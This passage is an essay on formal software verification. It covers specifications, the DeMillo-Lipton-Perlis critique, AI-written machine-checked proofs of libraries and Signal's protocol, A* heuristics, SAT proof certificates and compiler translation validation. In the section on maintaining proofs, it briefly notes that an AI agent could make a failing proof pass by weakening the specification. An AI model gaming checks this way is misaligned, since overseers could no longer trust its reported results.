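One might argue that a specification is missing only because the engineers were lazy, since whoever decided that XCON should put a module in one slot and not another could have written down why.

This is partly true. When McDermott's team rewrote R1, they eliminated about 150 rules by removing redundancy, generalising and simplifying, so some of the complexity had been avoidable. The Bell Canada developers could have stated their assumption about rule order. DEC could also have specified many physical constraints on a configuration separately from the rules: every component has a place, no two modules use the same slot, and no unit carries more than its permitted load. This list would have been much shorter than XCON and would have stayed true through most changes to the rules. McDermott had expected to need rules for recognising incorrect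 configurations. The program didn't need them because its other rules were enough to make the correct choice at each step, but they would have been a start on a specification.

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argue in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that the step from a program's purpose to its formal specification can never be formal, because the purpose is informal and often unstated. To show how messy the details can be, they cite the payroll of the French national railway, where each employee had more than 3,000 pay rates, which depended partly on how long the train was travelling uphill.

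The payroll is a better case for specification than they suggest. Pay rates come from agreements between people, which exist whether or not anyone writes a program. If the program pays a driver the flat rate for an uphill stretch, it is wrong because it violates the agreement. The specification would be long, might contain mistakes, and would need updating whenever the rates changed, but it would still be independent of the code. One could also specify shorter properties, such as that no one's pay is ever negative.

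XCON's choices between workable configurations are harder to specify, because much of the knowledge behind them was not available in advance. The experts could say what was wrong with a particular diagram, and while explaining they often mentioned related cases that nobody had written down. For two subtasks, they insisted that they had already told McDermott everything relevant, so he programmed those parts as fixed procedures, but the experts were wrong. A complete specification would have had to state the right configuration for every possible order, and collecting that information was most of the work of writing the rules.

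A practical test of a specification is whether someone could write it without seeing the program and then use it to find errors in the program. Specifications for sorting, compilation, pay agreements and the physical constraints on a cabinet all pass. A search ranking fails if its only complete description is the scoring formula, because a specification that repeats the formula will agree with the program even when the results are useless. Developers can still specify some properties of such a system, for example that the results never include a page its owner has withdrawn, and this requirement can stay the same when they adjust the formula.

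## The labour of proof, by hand and by AI

Developers who have a specification still need a proof. For decades people had to write proofs by hand, which took far longer than writing the program. By late 2026 AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs, some of them millions of lines long, about widely used software.

### Proofs that nobody reads

In the late 1970s DeMillo and colleagues argued that proofs would not make software trustworthy even if people wrote them. Their argument starts from mathematics, where published proofs are often wrong. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. On their account, mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read the proof, referee it, discuss it, restate it, generalise it and use it, which gives errors many chances to come to light.

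Proofs about programs get none of the scrutiny that mathematicians give one another's proofs. The theorems that mathematicians care about are usually short, while a theorem about a real program is as long and messy as its specification. The proof is mostly routine substitution, fills dozens of pages even for a very simple program, and doesn't help anyone prove anything else. DeMillo and colleagues thought that automation wouldn't help. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line package and returns hours later to find the message "VERIFIED" and a 20,000-line proof. If a person and a machine produced the proof together, the person's mistakes would still escape mathematicians' scrutiny.

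The usual reply is that a machine can check the proofs. In Lean or Rocq, a small core of the program accepts a step only if it follows one of a fixed list of logical rules. The core applies these rules equally strictly to every step, no matter who proposed it or how long and dull the proof is. People still have to trust the core, but it is short, and every proof in the system depends on it, so many people have a reason to examine it. The social process that DeMillo and colleagues wanted then takes place once, for the core, instead of separately for each proof.

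DeMillo and colleagues' own examples support this reply. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Rocq, about 60,000 lines long. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) calls it a landmark. DeMillo and colleagues also describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results, exchanged proofs and could not find errors in each other's work. A third group's proof then supported the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider, but DeMillo and colleagues still thought the result much less likely to be true than theorems that are easier to understand. If both groups had written their proofs for a checker, about the same statement, it would have rejected at least one of them.

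However, a checker can accept a proof that people don't yet understand. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He worked with Claude, the company's AI model, and released the proof as part of 17 million lines of Lean. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that he doesn't yet understand the proof, but that an argument that passes such strict computer checking will very probably satisfy him too. Hours after the announcement, the institute that offers a prize for the problem still listed it as unsolved.

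This is a real loss for mathematicians, who want to know why a theorem is true. Someone who relies on an operating system mainly needs to know that the theorem is true and that it is the right theorem. The Riemann hypothesis is short, and specialists can check that the Lean version states it correctly. The statement to be proved about a program may be thousands of lines long, and no checker can test whether it expresses what people wanted. The argument of DeMillo and colleagues still holds here, because few people will read such a statement and a mistake in it can go unnoticed for years.

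### The price of seL4 and CompCert

The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler showed that people could verify substantial programs, and how much work it took. Trend Reader (2026) reports that seL4 has roughly 8,700 lines of C and that a team of dozens took several years to verify it. The proof had about 200,000 lines, or about 23 per line of C. CompCert compiles C and has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code prescribes. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives the effort as twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert. These are almost certainly person-years, the combined working time of everyone involved.

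The proof of seL4 took twenty person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or about two lines per person per working day. At that rate, a program of ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to the code. This estimate is crude, because some of the work on seL4 went into tools that a later project could reuse, but it explains why hardly anyone has attempted a similar proof.

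AI first reduced this labour by helping experts. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a researcher at Galois, a formal methods company, reports that the programming agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed a person to manage the whole proof.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, a study it conducted with Theorem, a program verification company. The study reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, using specifications taken from existing tests.

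The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs in open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. A library's developers write a small test program for each part they want to fuzz. For an image library it might look like this invented example:

```
test(bytes):
    image = decode(bytes)
    if image is not empty:
        assert image.width > 0
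```

A fuzzer runs the test on one input after another and reports any crash or failed assertion. The test's few lines of code can also be read as a claim about all inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes theorems that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

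Claude turned the tests for 239 entry points into formal specifications and wrote the proofs, which Rocq checked. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), an average of about 750,000 per entry point. The total is 9,000 times the length of the proof that DeMillo and colleagues gave as an absurd example.

The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors with a comparatively simple instruction set. Because they apply to the compiled program, they do not need to assume that the compiler is correct. A proof about source code does need that assumption, unless the compiler has its own proof of correctness, as CompCert does.

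Attempts at a proof also uncovered bugs, because where a program is wrong some step of the proof can't go through. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* puts the number at hundreds and lists several:

- a counter that could drop below zero, after which a decompression routine could write outside its block of memory
- a fault in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory
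- a read outside the permitted range that depended on the order of operations on files
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files

The image decoder shows why fuzzers had missed some of these bugs for years. Fuzzers work best on small inputs, which they can run quickly and in large numbers, while a proof covers a 64 MB file as fully as a 64-byte one.

Anthropic stresses that software verified in this way can still have bugs, since each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof. The proofs cover single-threaded, statically linked programs running on a model of Linux. A statically linked program file contains its own copy of every library it uses. The study notes that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux, whereas the verified programs used musl, a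 simpler one. Fixing a bug that Claude finds in the source code helps everyone, but a proof that the RISC-V version never crashes doesn't strictly apply to the version on somebody's laptop, which has different instructions and a different C library. The theorems also don't cover functions that no fuzz test calls.

### Signal's protocol in machine code

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind presented a proof of a more ambitious property. Its system, AlphaProof Code, verified the core of libsignal, the library that implements the Signal Protocol. This protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code: Verifying Signal's Security at the Machine-Code Level* proves theorems about the library compiled for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set.

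According to Tom's Hardware, the team first decided what to cover and prepared AI agents for different roles, such as writing specifications and proofs. The agents, based on a Gemini model, then defined in Lean how AArch64 instructions, registers, memory and Linux processes behave. Next, people and agents wrote the specifications. The mathematical reasoning behind the protocol used about 1.2 million lines of Lean, and another 5.3 million lines connected that reasoning to the individual instructions of the compiled library.

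The proof about the protocol shows that an eavesdropper learns nothing if both phones follow the design, but it does not rule out mistakes in the code. The much longer proof about the instructions shows that the code follows the design.

The properties include secrecy, authentication (each person is really talking to the other) and limits on which messages a break-in exposes. If an attacker copies the keys from a phone on Tuesday, they should not be able to read Monday's messages, because the phone has already replaced and deleted the keys for those messages. The attacker should also be unable to read messages sent after the two phones have exchanged fresh secrets, unless they still have access to the phone.

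According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the verification took four weeks, and human experts reviewed every specification. After the proofs were complete, agents audited them and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review again. The four weeks are hard to compare with the twenty person-years for seL4. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto* notes that DeepMind has not disclosed the cost and that it benefited from earlier verification work on Signal. Agents can also work in parallel, so the four weeks may have involved a great deal of computation.

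The analysis found no new vulnerabilities. That could mean that the code is good or that the specifications are too weak to expose a fault, so the team put two real bugs that had already been fixed back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove that version secure, which might only mean that the agents missed a proof. The two proofs rule out specifications so weak that any program would satisfy them, although two bugs are a small sample.

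DeepMind's researchers report that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". Writing the specifications against real code also tested the published literature on the protocol. Libnanews' *Signal* says that the result rests on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust. Nobody has to read the 6.5 million lines of proof, but people do need to read those 26,000 lines, which are about three times the length of the seL4 kernel.

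The theorems also assume that the lowest level of the cryptography works correctly. They replace the basic encryption routines with contracts that state what each routine does, and they assume that attackers can't solve certain mathematical problems. They don't cover the rest of the Signal app. Tom's Hardware points out that a proof like this would probably not reveal malicious code elsewhere in an app if that code copied messages before the library encrypted them.

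### An ordinary program on an x86 processor

Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 worked on x86, the platform that the Anthropic study had left out. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the team believes is the first published proof about a complete run of an x86 program statically linked to glibc. The proof covers the program from when Linux starts it until it exits, including memory allocation, input and output.

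Much of the difficulty comes from library code that the program's author never sees. Before a C program reaches its main function, glibc on x86 executes around ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. One routine that glibc uses at this stage compares two strings. The musl version of it has 14 instructions and 4 jumps, while the speed-optimised version that glibc picks for the processor in question has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The proof had to cover that version's behaviour too.

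The theorem says that every run that reaches the main function ends in a specified way. It allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up, though it limits what the program can write in that case. Leip lists several assumptions, among them:

- the processor matches the one in the team's development machine
- a small piece of code that Linux places in every process is either the version on the test system or absent
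- Linux never refuses a request for memory
- nothing outside the program interferes with it
- the user has not changed glibc's optional settings

Someone with a different processor can't apply the theorem as it stands, because glibc might choose other routines. Like the Anthropic study, this work covers only single-threaded, statically linked programs. But it began in mid-September 2026, so a small team with AI help got this far in about six weeks.

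### What the theorems say

It would be a mistake to compare these projects by lines of proof, since they prove different kinds of property.

| Project | Program in the model | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 compiled test programs for RISC-V | No input under 64 MB causes a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion |
| Zellic and V12 | A compiled x86 program, including glibc | Every run that reaches the main function ends in a specified way |
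| AlphaProof Code | The core of Signal's library, compiled for ARM | Secrecy, authentication and protection around a break-in, given the contracts for low-level cryptography |
| CompCert | A C compiler | The compiled program behaves as the source code prescribes |
| seL4 | An operating-system kernel | Full functional correctness |

Absence of crashes is the weakest of these properties. An image decoder could satisfy it by returning a black square for every file. It is also the easiest to state, because it barely depends on what the program is for, so one study could cover 123 libraries. The property is still worth having because attackers often exploit memory errors.

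Stating the Signal theorems takes experts who know what the protocol is meant to achieve. Proving them would expose errors that never cause a crash, such as reusing a key that the phone should have deleted. Full functional correctness takes the most specification work, because someone must describe the right result of every operation. Many programs built around heuristics have no such description, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't provide one.

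### The remaining work on statements

An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much a good statement of what code should do helps a model find bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a benchmark of 21 known logic bugs, most of them in the database SQLite and the image library image-png. Claude Mythos 5 received the unrepaired code and had to find an input on which that code behaved differently from the repaired version. By attempting informal proofs of correctness, the model found 8 of the bugs from the source code alone and all 21 when the researchers also supplied the invariant that the code was supposed to satisfy. With ordinary code review, it found 11 without the invariant and 20 with it.

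Since the model was the same in both conditions, the difference comes from the invariants. The difference probably overstates their value in practice, because the researchers knew which invariant each bug violated, and giving it to the model also hinted at where to look. A developer hunting for unknown bugs would have to write down many invariants, most of which the code already satisfies.

Some software already has a good statement of what it should do. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes turning the algorithm in a published standard into a formal specification and proving that the company's code agrees with it. A program can also serve as the specification of its replacement. Theorem's *lf-lean* does this for translations from Rocq to Lean. A tool uses the original to generate a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy, and AI models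 then write the translation and the proof. The method carries over any mistakes in the original.

Otherwise someone has to write the statement, and giving that job to the AI as well is risky. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, warns against systems in which AI sets both the goals and the proofs, comparing them to exams written by the candidates themselves. An AI can still draft a specification, but if it misunderstands the program's purpose, it may write a specification and a proof that agree with each other and are both useless.

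Even in mathematics, a checked proof doesn't replace expert judgement. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Claude to formalise the main theorems behind a cryptographic compiler, which depended on thirty pages of unreviewed arguments. He took the result as strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but not as a substitute for peer review. Reviewers can ask whether the assumptions are reasonable, which a proof checker cannot do.

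### Keeping a proof up to date

Programs change, and a proof about one version doesn't guarantee anything about the next. DeMillo and colleagues describe a text editor at Berkeley that contained a fast text-search algorithm with a proof of correctness. A system programmer who didn't understand the algorithm replaced it with a slower one.

Suppose a developer rewrites the binary search from earlier so that high marks the position just after the last candidate. The program now starts with high = n and loops while low < high. Callers get the same answers, so the specification stays the same. But under the old invariant, every element after position high is larger than the key, and the new proof needs this to hold at position high too. It also needs a new argument that the loop ends. The old proof may fail even if the program is correct, so somebody has to find out whether the program has a bug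 or the proof is just outdated.

A proof can also break when nobody has changed the program. Automatic solvers use heuristics to decide which facts to combine first, and developers usually give them a time limit. A new version of the solver may try the facts in a different order and run out of time on a formula that used to take two seconds. The theorem is still true, but the developers no longer have a proof that the tool accepts. Proof scripts that use automated steps, such as "simplify this expression", can fail in a similar way if a new version simplifies the expression differently.

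Proofs about machine code are especially sensitive to change. A new compiler version can change instructions throughout a program even if the source code stays the same, and the theorem about the old compiled file doesn't cover the new one. Parts of the proof that don't mention individual instructions may carry over, such as Signal's 1.2 million lines of reasoning about the protocol.

One way to manage this is to recheck the proofs after every code change, just as many teams already rerun their tests. Signal did this for part of its code before DeepMind's project. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* reports that proofs about the core of a new component run automatically and raise an error when a change breaks an expected invariant. Signal's own engineers maintain and extend these proofs as part of their normal work. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library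 Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes thousands of proofs that run the same way for Rust's standard library, which is still far from fully verified.

A proof about a hand-written model has a different risk, because it still passes when the code changes. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that the developers of a blockchain system proved a property of a model of its balance checks before anyone had written the code, and found a design bug within weeks. The proof applied to the program only after they showed that the C++ function was equivalent to the model.

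AI may help more with maintenance than with first proofs, because repairing a proof is repetitive work that people dislike. In the Anthropic study, Claude corrected bugs it had found and generated new proofs for the corrected programs. If that continues to take little work, a frequently changing program like XCON, where about half the rules changed every year, would no longer be a hopeless candidate for proof. But developers would have to prevent the agent from editing the specification, because it could otherwise make a failing proof pass by weakening the theorem.

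### How far this may go

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Willison (2025), in *Prediction*, summarises his reasons: code written by AI needs stronger checks, and AI makes the notoriously difficult verification tools easier to use. The results of the following autumn support the second reason, but they came from AI companies and specialists, not ordinary developers proving things about their own programs. Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of existing proofs to reduce the cost substantially. DeepMind's researchers mention medical devices and power grids as later targets.

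In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, John D. Cook, a consultant in applied mathematics, estimates that formalising a 166-page proof from OpenAI by hand would take 132,800 person-hours, whereas OpenAI's system took 17 hours. The estimate assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of an undergraduate textbook, and the 17 hours do not account for the price of the computation. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, the work would still take about 13,000 person-hours by hand. The comparison is for a theorem whose proof was already on paper.

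Sceptics mostly doubt the parts of the job outside the proof. *funding formal methods for the cyberpocalypse* calls it foolish to pay for AI-written, verified replacements for popular open-source programs, because much of what those programs are supposed to do exists only in folklore and old email chains. The essay argues for more funding for verification tools, provided they protect infrastructure people depend on. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends also funding other defences that work on larger codebases and deliver results sooner.

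According to slides that Lean (2026) published in June, turning a program and its specification into formulas to be proved, as solver-based tools do, "has not scaled so far" in the proof assistants Rocq or Lean. The projects of October and November nevertheless completed proofs about real machine code. The 750,000 lines per entry point in the Anthropic study suggest that they did so partly through sheer volume, which is practical only while computation is cheap.

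There is good evidence that more libraries will be proved not to crash, and that code with a written standard, especially cryptography, will be proved to follow it. The evidence is much weaker for a whole operating system or web browser. Those programs run many threads at once, load libraries while running, and change every day, and the Anthropic and Zellic models leave out threads and dynamic linking. Better AI may remove these limits, since they concern the difficulty of the proof. A browser's developers would still have to decide what their thousands of heuristics are supposed to guarantee.

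## Proving the core and checking what the heuristics produce

Developers can prove properties of a program without deciding what its heuristics should achieve. Sometimes they can prove a theorem about the core (the rest of the program) that holds whatever the heuristics do. In other cases, they leave the whole search unproved and check each answer before anyone uses it.

### A* search

A* (pronounced "A star") looks for the cheapest path through a network, such as the shortest route on a road map. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, published the algorithm together with a proof. For each place n that it reaches, A* records g(n), the cost of the cheapest path to n found so far, and a pointer to the previous place on that path. A heuristic supplies h(n), an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal, which is 0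 at the goal itself. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the start on a list of open places.
2. Take the place with the smallest g(n) + h(n) off the list, preferring the goal if there is a tie. If the list is empty, report that there is no path.
3. If this place is the goal, follow the pointers back to the start and return that path.
4. Otherwise, look at every place that a single road connects to n. If the place is new, or going through n is cheaper than the recorded cost, record the new cost and pointer and put the place on the list. Go back to step 2.

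Suppose there are three places, S, A and G. The road from S to G has length 3, and the roads from S to A and from A to G each have length 1. The shortest path from S to G goes through A and has length 2. After A* has processed S, the list contains G, with a total of 3 + 0 = 3, and A, with a total of 1 + h(A). If the heuristic estimates 5 at A, the total for A is 6, so A* takes G and returns the longer, direct road. If the estimate is 1 or less, the total for A is at most 2, so A* takes A first, finds the path through A to G, and returns it.

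The estimate of 5 led to a worse path, but any path A* returns is real, whatever the heuristic. Only step 4 writes pointers, and only for real roads. Since every road has a positive cost, the recorded cost falls with each step back along the pointers, so they can't run in a circle and must lead to the start. The heuristic affects only the order in which step 2 takes places off the list. On a finite map, A* also always stops, and it finds a path if there is one, because a place returns to the list only when A* has found a lower-cost route to it, which can happen only finitely many times.

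Finding the cheapest path does depend on the heuristic. Hart and colleagues proved that A* returns a cheapest path if the heuristic is admissible, meaning that h(n) is never greater than the true remaining cost. Suppose the cheapest path costs C and A* is about to return one that costs more. Some place n on the cheapest path is then still on the list, and A* has already found the cheapest way to reach it, so g(n) plus the true remaining cost is exactly C. Since h(n) is no greater than the true remaining cost, g(n) + h(n) is at most C, which is less than the total for the goal. Step 2 would therefore have taken n before the goal.

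On a road map, the straight-line distance to the goal is admissible because no road can be shorter than a straight line. Admissibility is sufficient but not necessary for A* to find the best path. In the example, an estimate of 1.5 at A is too high, but A* still finds the best path.

Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*, prove a related theorem that also covers inadmissible heuristics. The cost of the path that A* returns exceeds that of the best path by at most the largest overestimate at any place on the best path. With an estimate of 2 at A, which is 1 too high, the totals for A and G tie at 3. A* breaks the tie in favor of the goal and returns the direct road, which costs 1 more than the best path. With an estimate of 5, the theorem allows an excess of 4, although the actual excess is still 1. To use the theorem, someone has to bound the overestimate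 without knowing the true costs, which the search is meant to find.

This is difficult if the heuristic is a neural network. For a Rubik's Cube, a traditional heuristic looks up how many moves it takes to solve the eight corner pieces alone. It is admissible because any sequence of moves that solves the whole cube also solves the corners. Learned heuristics can guide the search better, but *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) notes that they regularly overestimate. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained networks with a penalty for overestimating and reduced the rate to about one in a million, but the optimality theorem requires that there be no overestimates.

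### Keeping the heuristic separate

A theorem that holds for every heuristic stays true when developers replace the heuristic. If XCON had been built around a core proved never to put two modules in the same slot, engineers could have kept changing the rules without redoing the proof.

The heuristic must have no other way to interfere with the core. The proof about A* treats h as a mathematical function that takes a place and returns a number. A real C function might run forever, so the search would never finish. It might also write past the end of an array and change the pointers, so A* could return a path that doesn't exist. Developers can prevent both by running the heuristic as a separate process with a time limit, but they then rely on the operating system to enforce the limit and stop the heuristic from writing to the core's memory.

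The core also has to limit the heuristic's choices. In the browser that must never unload a tab containing a half-written message, the core could list the tabs that are safe to unload and let the heuristic choose one. If the heuristic returned a tab that wasn't on the list, the core would ignore it. The proof would cover only two small parts of the browser, the code that makes the list and the code that unloads the tab.

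### How to check a SAT solver

Proving the core is sometimes impractical. Modern SAT solvers are large, heavily optimised and frequently changed, so a proof about their code would need constant repair, and it is easier to check their answers.

A SAT solver receives a formula made of clauses. Each clause is a list of alternatives, such as "x or not y", at least one of which must be true. If the solver finds values that satisfy every clause, anyone can check them. But Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out that the answer "unsatisfiable" gives the user nothing to inspect. Verification depends on this answer, because it means the program has no counterexample. The solver therefore has to supply a certificate, extra output that lets a simple checker confirm this particular answer.

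The process has several steps:

1. The solver searches. It guesses a value for one variable and works out which other values follow. If this makes a clause false, the solver learns a new clause that rules out the combination of guesses responsible, and then goes back. Heuristics decide which variable to guess, when to start again, and which learned clauses to delete to save memory.
2. The solver writes each learned clause to a log. A log that proves unsatisfiability ends with the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can never be true. In the DRAT format, the log lists the clauses that the solver adds and deletes. The LRAT format also gives hints, which name the earlier clauses that justify each new one.
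3. If the solver writes DRAT, another tool finds the hints. This tool needs no proof, because the final check would expose a wrong hint. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) observes that it might even produce a correct proof from an incorrect one.
4. A verified checker reads the original formula and the log. It follows the hints and accepts only if every step it relies on is valid. A machine-checked theorem states that if the checker accepts, the formula is unsatisfiable.

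Philipp gives an example with four clauses. The last two lines below are the log:

```
1:  x or y
2:  x or not y
3:  not x or y
4:  not x or not y

5:  x              hints: 1, 2
6:  (empty)        hints: 5, 3, 4
```

To check line 5, suppose x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. So x must be true. For line 6, clause 5 makes x true and clause 3 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false, so no values of x and y satisfy all four clauses.

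With a different heuristic, the solver might have guessed y first. It would have logged "y" with hints 1 and 3, then the empty clause with its own hints. The checker would accept that log too, without any information about why the solver chose either variable. If clause 4 were missing, setting both variables to true would satisfy the formula, so the checker would reject any derivation of the empty clause.

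DRAT and LRAT also allow some clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding them can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. This is useful for problems with symmetry. For example, if the problem is to split items into two interchangeable groups, the solver can assume that a particular item is in the first group, because any solution that puts it in the second is still a solution after swapping the groups.

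### A proof of 200 terabytes

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) applied this method to an open mathematical problem. A Pythagorean triple consists of positive whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem was whether all positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither group contains all three numbers of a triple. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for those up to 7,825.

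A computer can check in a second that a split of the first 7,824 positive integers into two sets leaves no Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) in either set. The proof that no such split exists for the first 7,825 filled almost 200 terabytes. The solver had divided the problem into a million cases, so the proof also had to show that these cases covered every possibility.

The researchers estimated that the computation would take about 300,000 hours of processor time with the default settings for the heuristic that divided the problem. After they adjusted the heuristic's constants by hand, it took about 35,000 hours. Nobody proved that the new constants were good, but no proof was needed because the checker doesn't use them.

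The checker in that project was unverified. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a later check of the proof with a verified checker. The researchers regenerated the proof, which took up 175 terabytes, or 389 after they added hints. The verified checker confirmed all million cases in 2,608 days of processor time, compared with 508 days for solving them. The result still assumes that the formula correctly expresses the mathematical problem. The program that wrote the formula had only 19 lines of C, so people could check it by reading it.

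*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) showed that one can colour the numbers from 1 to 160 with five colours so that a, b and a + b never all have the same colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 161. The proof was even larger, at 2,000 terabytes. Finding it took over 14 years of processor time, and checking it took about 36.

A certificate makes the check simple, but not always fast. Checking has taken fewer resources in some recent projects. *SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (2026) reports that a verified checker needed less time and memory than one of the solvers whose answers it checked. In *Happy Ending* (2024), the solver sent its log to a verified checker as it ran, so the researchers didn't have to store huge log files. But nobody knows a proof format in which every unsatisfiable formula has a reasonably short proof, and most complexity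 theorists doubt that one exists.

The checker itself also has to read the original problem. Philipp found that Sundance, a new SMT solver, ignored commands that withdraw an earlier assumption. It could therefore report a contradiction that depended on a withdrawn assumption, with a valid certificate for a different problem from the one the user posed.

### Certificates for the best path

A certificate can also show that no better answer exists. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) modified A* to output a certificate proving that its plan has the lowest possible cost. The certificate describes an invariant that relates each state to the cost of reaching it.

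For the example with S, A and G, the invariant could be:

- reaching S costs at least 0
- reaching A costs at least 1
- reaching G costs at least 2

The lower bound holds at the start, S, where the cost is 0. Going from S to A adds 1, so the cost at A is at least 1. A path to G either goes through A, for a total of at least 2, or takes the direct road from S, which costs 3. Every path to G therefore costs at least 2, so a path that costs 2 is optimal.

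This check doesn't need the heuristic to be admissible. If an estimate of 5 led A* to return the path of cost 3, a sound checker would reject any certificate claiming that 3 was the minimum, because a cheaper path exists. Users can therefore trust that an answer is optimal if its certificate passes, even if the program sometimes returns worse answers. However, A* must be able to produce the certificate. The method of Dold and colleagues covers heuristics whose reasoning a program can efficiently express as inequalities between sums of true-or-false variables. They demonstrate it for two established kinds of heuristic, but a neural network that outputs only a number provides no reasoning to express this way.

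### Checking each run of a compiler

For each program a compiler translates, translation validation checks whether the output behaves like the original.

CompCert, the verified C compiler, uses this method for register allocation. A processor has a small number of registers, which are its fastest storage places, while a program can have any number of variables. Two variables can share a register only if the program never needs both values at the same time. Consider this fragment:

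```
a = read()
b = read()
c = a + b
print(c)
print(b)
```

Here a and b need different registers, because the third line uses both. The program no longer needs a after that, so the compiler can put c in a's register. If it put c in b's register, the last line would print the wrong value.

Finding an allocation that uses as few registers as possible is hard, so CompCert uses an unproved heuristic. It then runs a checker to confirm that each instruction's inputs will be in the right places. CompCert's developers proved in Rocq that if the checker accepts the allocation, the program behaves as it did before. If the checker rejects it, compilation stops with an error. CompCert's overall theorem allows this because it applies only when the compiler produces a program.

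Alive2 applies translation validation to LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler components that nobody has verified as a whole. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that the tool takes a function before and after optimisation. It either proves that the new version correctly refines the old one or gives inputs for which it doesn't.

Refinement is weaker than identical behaviour, because the compiler may choose what happens when the original behaviour is undefined. In C, for example, a compiler may replace "x + 1 > x" with "true" for a signed integer x. The two differ only when x is the largest possible integer, and C leaves x + 1 undefined in that case. The opposite replacement would be wrong, because it would make a defined result undefined.

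Alive2 found 47 new bugs when run on LLVM's own unit tests, and LLVM's developers had fixed 28 of them by publication. A related paper, *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model*, reports 21 bugs in optimisations that involve memory. These bugs had survived in a compiler with many users and extensive tests.

Alive2 gives a weaker guarantee than CompCert's checker. It examines loops only up to a chosen number of repetitions and limits the time and memory for each check (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021). If the limit is four repetitions, it can miss an error that first appears in the fifth. There is also no machine-checked proof that Alive2 itself is correct. Accepting these limits made Alive2 fully automatic and usable without changes to LLVM, which is why it could find so many bugs.

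### Why an untrusted AI can write proofs

Proof assistants also separate finding a proof from checking it. Much of a proof assistant consists of tactics, programs that search for proofs, often using heuristics. A statement counts as a theorem only if a small core, called the kernel, has checked every step of its proof.

One way to enforce this, still used by Isabelle, comes from the 1970s proof assistant LCF. In LCF's programming language, theorems are values of a special type that only the kernel can create. For example, one kernel function takes the theorems "P implies Q" and "P" and returns the theorem "Q". A tactic can call such functions in any order, but has no other way to make a theorem. A badly written tactic may run forever or fail to find a proof, but it can't turn a false statement into a theorem. In Lean and Rocq, tactics instead build a complete proof, which the kernel then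 checks.

An AI model can replace a tactic. If its proof addressed the wrong problem, cited a lemma that doesn't exist or contained an invalid step, the kernel would reject it. The AI-written proofs about Signal and the open-source libraries relied on this check, although researchers have found bugs in proof checkers and kernels.

Philipp used this arrangement to build the checkers themselves. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote 44,653 lines of definitions and proofs in Isabelle, as well as faster checkers in Rust. A person reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

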